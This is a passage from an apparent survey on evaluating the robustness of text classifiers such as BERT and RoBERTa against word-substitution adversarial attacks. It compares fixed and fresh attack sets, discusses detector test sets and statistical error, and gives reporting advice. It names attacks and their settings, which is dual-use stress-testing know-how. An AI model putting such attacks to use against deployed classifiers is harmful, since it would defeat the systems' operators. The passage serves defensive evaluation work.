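A tester can run a greedy attack once to get results for several caps on the share of words changed. TextFooler, for example, stops as soon as the label changes, so a lower cap only makes it stop earlier. The tester can run it with a 30% cap, record how many words it had changed when it succeeded, and use that count to work out whether it would also have succeeded at 5% and 15%. Doing this for TextFooler and DeepWordBug removes 96 of the 288 runs. It doesn't work for limits such as minimum similarity, which affect what replacements the attack can choose.

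### Fresh attacks and fixed collections

Reusing old adversarial texts would save far more. The tester attacks one classifier, keeps the edited texts, and gives the same texts to every defended model. Si, Zhang and colleagues (2020) measured how misleading this can be in the paper that introduced MixADA, *Better Robustness by More Coverage*. They trained BERT three times on IMDB, changing only the random seed, and attacked the first copy to build the fixed set of adversarial texts. The table shows accuracy in per cent on 488 reviews.

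| Copy of BERT | TextFooler, fixed texts | TextFooler, fresh attack | PWWS, fixed texts | PWWS, fresh attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, used to build the fixed texts | 3.5 | 3.5 | 23.4 | 23.4 |
| Second | 76.6 | 1.6 | 69.9 | 25.6 |
| Third | 76.2 | 2.5 | 65.8 | 30.1 |

Retraining the undefended classifier with a new random seed raised accuracy on the fixed TextFooler texts by 73 points, to 77%. Those texts exploit quirks of the first copy, and an attacker who can query the second copy soon finds other quirks to exploit. Anyone who tests a defence on a fixed collection should therefore compare it with a second undefended copy, because a defence that scored 77% on this set would have done no better than a new seed.

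Si and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained BERT and RoBERTa on attacked texts. The classifiers did well on a fixed set of texts, but against a fresh TextFooler attack on IMDB, the training raised BERT's accuracy only from 1.6% to 3.1%.

In *Robust Text Classification*, Sourati, Deshpande and colleagues (2023) found that networks that classify a text by its distance from learned typical examples were more robust than ordinary models against both fresh attacks and fixed texts. Training on attacked texts helped even more, but that result is hard to interpret because they tested such training only on fixed texts, where Si and colleagues had found its benefit exaggerated.

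Sourati and colleagues tried to make their collection less specific to one model. They attacked BERT, RoBERTa and a smaller version of BERT, and kept only the texts on which the attack fooled all three. When they used the BAE attack on a set of encyclopedia entries, they started with 800 successful attacks per model and kept 347 original texts. This filtering selects for texts that are easy to attack, which makes the collection harder for a new model, but the edits still weren't chosen to fool that model.

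Asthana, Xie and colleagues (2022) offer a much larger fixed collection in *TCAB*, with 1.5 million successful attacks. They ran twelve attacks on the models BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, using three sentiment datasets and three of abusive comments, with at most 500 queries per text. They built the collection to train programs that recognise which attack produced a text, not to test robustness. It is also a flawed robustness test because some attacks change the correct label. When crowdworkers judged a sample of 5,581 texts, about 81% of the abuse texts kept their original label, but only about half of the sentiment texts did. A classifier marked wrong on one of the other sentiment texts may well be right.

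Fixed collections still show how a defence handles an attacker who reuses old texts without querying the classifier, and if their labels are sound, every error on them is a real error. They also need little enough computation to run after every update. They can also expose false robustness, as texts built to fool an ordinary DeBERTa did for DDi-AT. Good results on a fixed collection don't show that the classifier would withstand a direct attack, so testing that requires fresh attacks.

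### What a detector's test set leaves out

Tests of adversarial detectors usually use a fixed collection of examples, made by attacking the classifier that the detector protects. Researchers often keep only the successful attacks, as Tuck and Verma did. But a deployed detector also receives failed attempts, and an attack that rarely succeeds produces mostly failures.

Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, published a collection of both successful and failed attacks. Against BERT on AG News, TextFooler succeeded on 81% of texts, BAE on 14%, and a stricter version of TextFooler on 5%. A test set of only successful attacks would leave out 95 of every 100 attempts by the stricter TextFooler. When Yoo and colleagues included the failed attempts, their detector did about as well as before on TextFooler and PWWS, but much worse on BAE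 and the stricter TextFooler.

Gao and colleagues tested five detectors on three datasets and three attacks, with and without failed attack attempts. Including the failed attempts lowered accuracy in 41 of the 45 comparisons. Their own detector adds a fixed shift to a text's embeddings and flags the text if the label changes. Under TextFooler on AG News, its accuracy fell from 95.8% to 88.6%. This is probably because the shift can easily push back a text that has just crossed the boundary between two classes, while a failed attempt may still be well inside the correct class.

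Missing a failed attack does less harm than missing a successful one, because the classifier still labels the text correctly when an attack fails. Yoo and colleagues add that some failed attacks are almost identical to the original text, so no detector could be expected to flag them. It is best to report detection rates for successful and failed attacks separately.

The mix of attacked and ordinary texts in a test also affects a detector's score. On IMDB, Yoo and colleagues' detector caught 98.8% of successful attacks by the strict TextFooler while flagging 10% of ordinary reviews. Its F1 score was 95.0% with equal numbers of each, but 73.7% with about nine ordinary reviews per attacked one, although the detector itself had not changed.

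Finally, a detector shouldn't be trained on one version of a text and tested on another. Asthana and colleagues put all versions of each original in the same part of their dataset. *Understanding, Detecting, and Separating Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Samples in Text Classification* (2022), which reuses the collection by Yoo and colleagues, also avoids testing on both a text and its altered copy.

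### How much of a result is luck?

In the benchmark by Li and colleagues, FreeLB++ had 45.3% accuracy under TextFooler on 1,000 IMDB reviews. Another random 1,000 would have given a slightly different figure. For a measured accuracy $p$ on $n$ texts, the 95% interval extends either way by about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.453 \times 0.547}{1000}} = 0.031$$

so the interval runs from 42.2% to 48.4%. Halving its width takes four times as many texts.

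Comparing two defences is harder, because both scores vary with the sample. Under BERT-Attack on IMDB, FreeLB++ scored 39.9% and SAFER 38.5%. If each had been tested on a separate random sample of 1,000 reviews, the 95% interval for the 1.4-point difference would extend 4.3 points either way.

Attacking both defences on the same texts can narrow this a great deal, because a very easy or very hard text then affects both scores equally. Let $b$ be the number of texts that only the first defence gets right and $c$ the number that only the second gets right. The interval for the difference is

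$$\frac{b-c}{n} \pm \frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

When two classifiers are tested on the same texts, the difference in their accuracy depends only on the texts that one gets right and the other gets wrong. A lead of 1.4 points on 1,000 texts could therefore be strong or weak evidence that one is better, depending on how many such texts there are.

| Texts that only one defence gets right | Only the first | Only the second | 95% interval for the lead, in points |
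|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 27 | 13 | 0.2 to 2.6 |
| 100 | 57 | 43 | −0.6 to 3.4 |
| 400 | 207 | 193 | −2.5 to 5.3 |

The lead is distinguishable from luck only in the first row. Li and colleagues published totals but not results for each text, so readers can't tell which row applies to FreeLB++ and SAFER.

These intervals don't account for random variation between training runs. Si and colleagues also trained RoBERTa three times on IMDB with different seeds. Under fresh PWWS attacks, the three copies scored 16.0%, 27.5% and 17.2%. All three were tested on the same 488 reviews, so the choice of reviews can't explain the 11.5-point gap between the highest and lowest scores. A researcher who trained each model only once could easily mistake a gap of that size for the effect of a defence.

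Three runs can show that scores vary, but they are too few to estimate precisely how much. The mean of RoBERTa's three scores is 20.2%, with a 95% interval that extends almost 16 points either way. The meaning of an error margin also depends on what the study repeated. Yoo and colleagues report small margins from three repetitions, but each repetition redrew the test texts and kept the same trained classifiers, so the margins don't measure how much results would vary if the classifiers were retrained.

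### Full test sets or more training runs?

Wang and Lin argue that researchers should attack entire test sets, because a small subset may not fully show how robust a defence is. This was practical for them because the test sets for their four classification tasks contain only 1,066 to 1,821 texts each, compared with 7,600 for AG News and 25,000 for IMDB.

Attack time rises quickly on larger test sets. Yoo and colleagues needed up to 44 hours to attack 5,000 IMDB reviews with the strict version of TextFooler. At that speed, running one attack on one classifier over the full test set would take about nine days. Si and colleagues found the full set prohibitively slow, so they used 488 reviews. Gupta and colleagues limited themselves to 1,000 AG News texts because they had seven models and five attacks to combine.

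A random sample gives an unbiased estimate, so using the full test set only improves precision. For an accuracy near 45%, attacking all 7,600 AG News texts instead of 1,000 would narrow the margin of error from 3.1 points to 1.1. But seven training runs with 1,000 texts each need fewer attacks than one run on the full set. If scores varied between runs as much as RoBERTa's did, with a standard deviation of about 6 points, averaging seven runs would cut the error from this variation to about 2.4 points. Using the full test set wouldn't reduce that error. When attacks are slow, extra training runs are usually a better use of time, provided that every defence is tested on the same published sample of texts.

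### Combining several attacks into one figure

After running several attacks, most researchers want a single number for each defence. The simplest is the mean accuracy across attacks. *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* (2024), which builds a test for Tibetan language models, defines robustness as the average accuracy over several fixed sets of attacked texts. Another choice is the lowest accuracy under any attack. Both are easy to calculate from Li and colleagues' published AG News results.

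| Defence | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-Attack | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.1 | 23.5 | 27.2 | 23.3 | 19.1 |
| Augmentation | 38.6 | 43.3 | 42.9 | 41.6 | 38.6 |
| RanMASK | 37.9 | 45.0 | 49.5 | 44.1 | 37.9 |
| FreeLB++ | 51.5 | 55.9 | 41.8 | 49.7 | 41.8 |

FreeLB++ ranks first by both the mean and the lowest accuracy. RanMASK is ahead of augmentation by the mean but 0.7 points behind by the lowest accuracy, a gap within sampling error.

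The mean accuracy across attacks depends on which attacks the tester includes. Adding a weak attack raises it, and adding three attacks similar to TextFooler makes it mostly a measure of resistance to TextFooler. The mean is a sensible estimate only if the attacks appear in roughly the proportions that the operator expects to meet. The lowest accuracy under any one attack can't rise when the tester adds another, so adding a weak attack can't make the defence look stronger.

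An attacker with several tools can do better than either figure suggests, by trying a second attack on each text that withstood the first. The measure that fits this attacker is the share of texts that survive every attack. If $x_i^{(a)}$ is the text that attack $a$ produces from $x_i$, then

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\prod_{a}\mathbb{I}\{f(x_i^{(a)}) = y_i\} \;\leq\; \min_a \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{I}\{f(x_i^{(a)}) = y_i\}$$

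A text counts as correct only if the classifier labels it correctly under every attack. The share of texts that meet this standard can't exceed the lowest accuracy under any single attack, because a text that survives all the attacks also survives the most damaging one. The share can be far lower than that. If two attacks each leave half of the texts correctly labelled, the share that survives both is 50% when the same half survives and zero when opposite halves do.

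Nobody can calculate this share from totals alone. It could be anywhere from 0 to 41.8% for FreeLB++ and from 0 to 37.9% for RanMASK, so the published table doesn't show which is better against an attacker with all three tools. The overlap between attacks also varies with the data. Asthana and colleagues found that all twelve of their attacks often succeeded on the same news-site comment, but that more than three rarely succeeded on the same IMDB review. This difference may be partly because some attacks covered far fewer of the reviews than others. Where the overlap really is small, several attacks together would do much more damage than the strongest one alone.

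### Software and reporting

Three free libraries provide most of the tools for such a test. TextAttack and OpenAttack supply ready-made attacks, and TextDefender, by Li and colleagues, adds implementations of the defences from their benchmark. When Wang and Lin wrote in January 2025, neither TextAttack nor OpenAttack included any attack from after 2020. A tester who wants a newer attack may have to run its inventors' own code and manually set the same limits as for the other attacks.

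Attacks with the same name can also differ between libraries. When Asthana and colleagues ran two versions of TextBugger on IMDB reviews, TextAttack's succeeded on 57% and OpenAttack's on 79%, though the two runs used different numbers of reviews. The original BERT-Attack considers up to 48 replacements for each fragment of a word, so a word in four fragments can have up to $48^4$, or about 5.3 million, possible replacements. Tuck and Verma avoided this by using TextDefender's version, which swaps whole words. A report should therefore give the library, its version and every setting that differs from the default.

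Wang and Lin's benchmark adds the "performance drop rate", the share of clean accuracy lost under attack, to the usual four measures. For classification on a full test set, it is identical to the attack success rate, so it adds no information. It can also stay the same when a defence lowers accuracy. If a defence cut clean accuracy from 90% to 60% and accuracy under attack from 45% to 30%, the drop rate would be 50% with or without the defence.

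Reporting raw counts is simpler and more useful. *SemRoDe* (2024) records how many attacks succeeded, how many failed, and how many texts were skipped because the classifier already had them wrong. Readers can work out clean accuracy, accuracy under attack and success rate from those three numbers, whichever definitions the researchers prefer. A file with the outcome for each text, attack and training run would also let readers make paired comparisons and calculate the share of texts that survive every attack. Papers should also state whether the attacks were fresh. Some left this so unclear that Si and colleagues had to email the researchers to find out.
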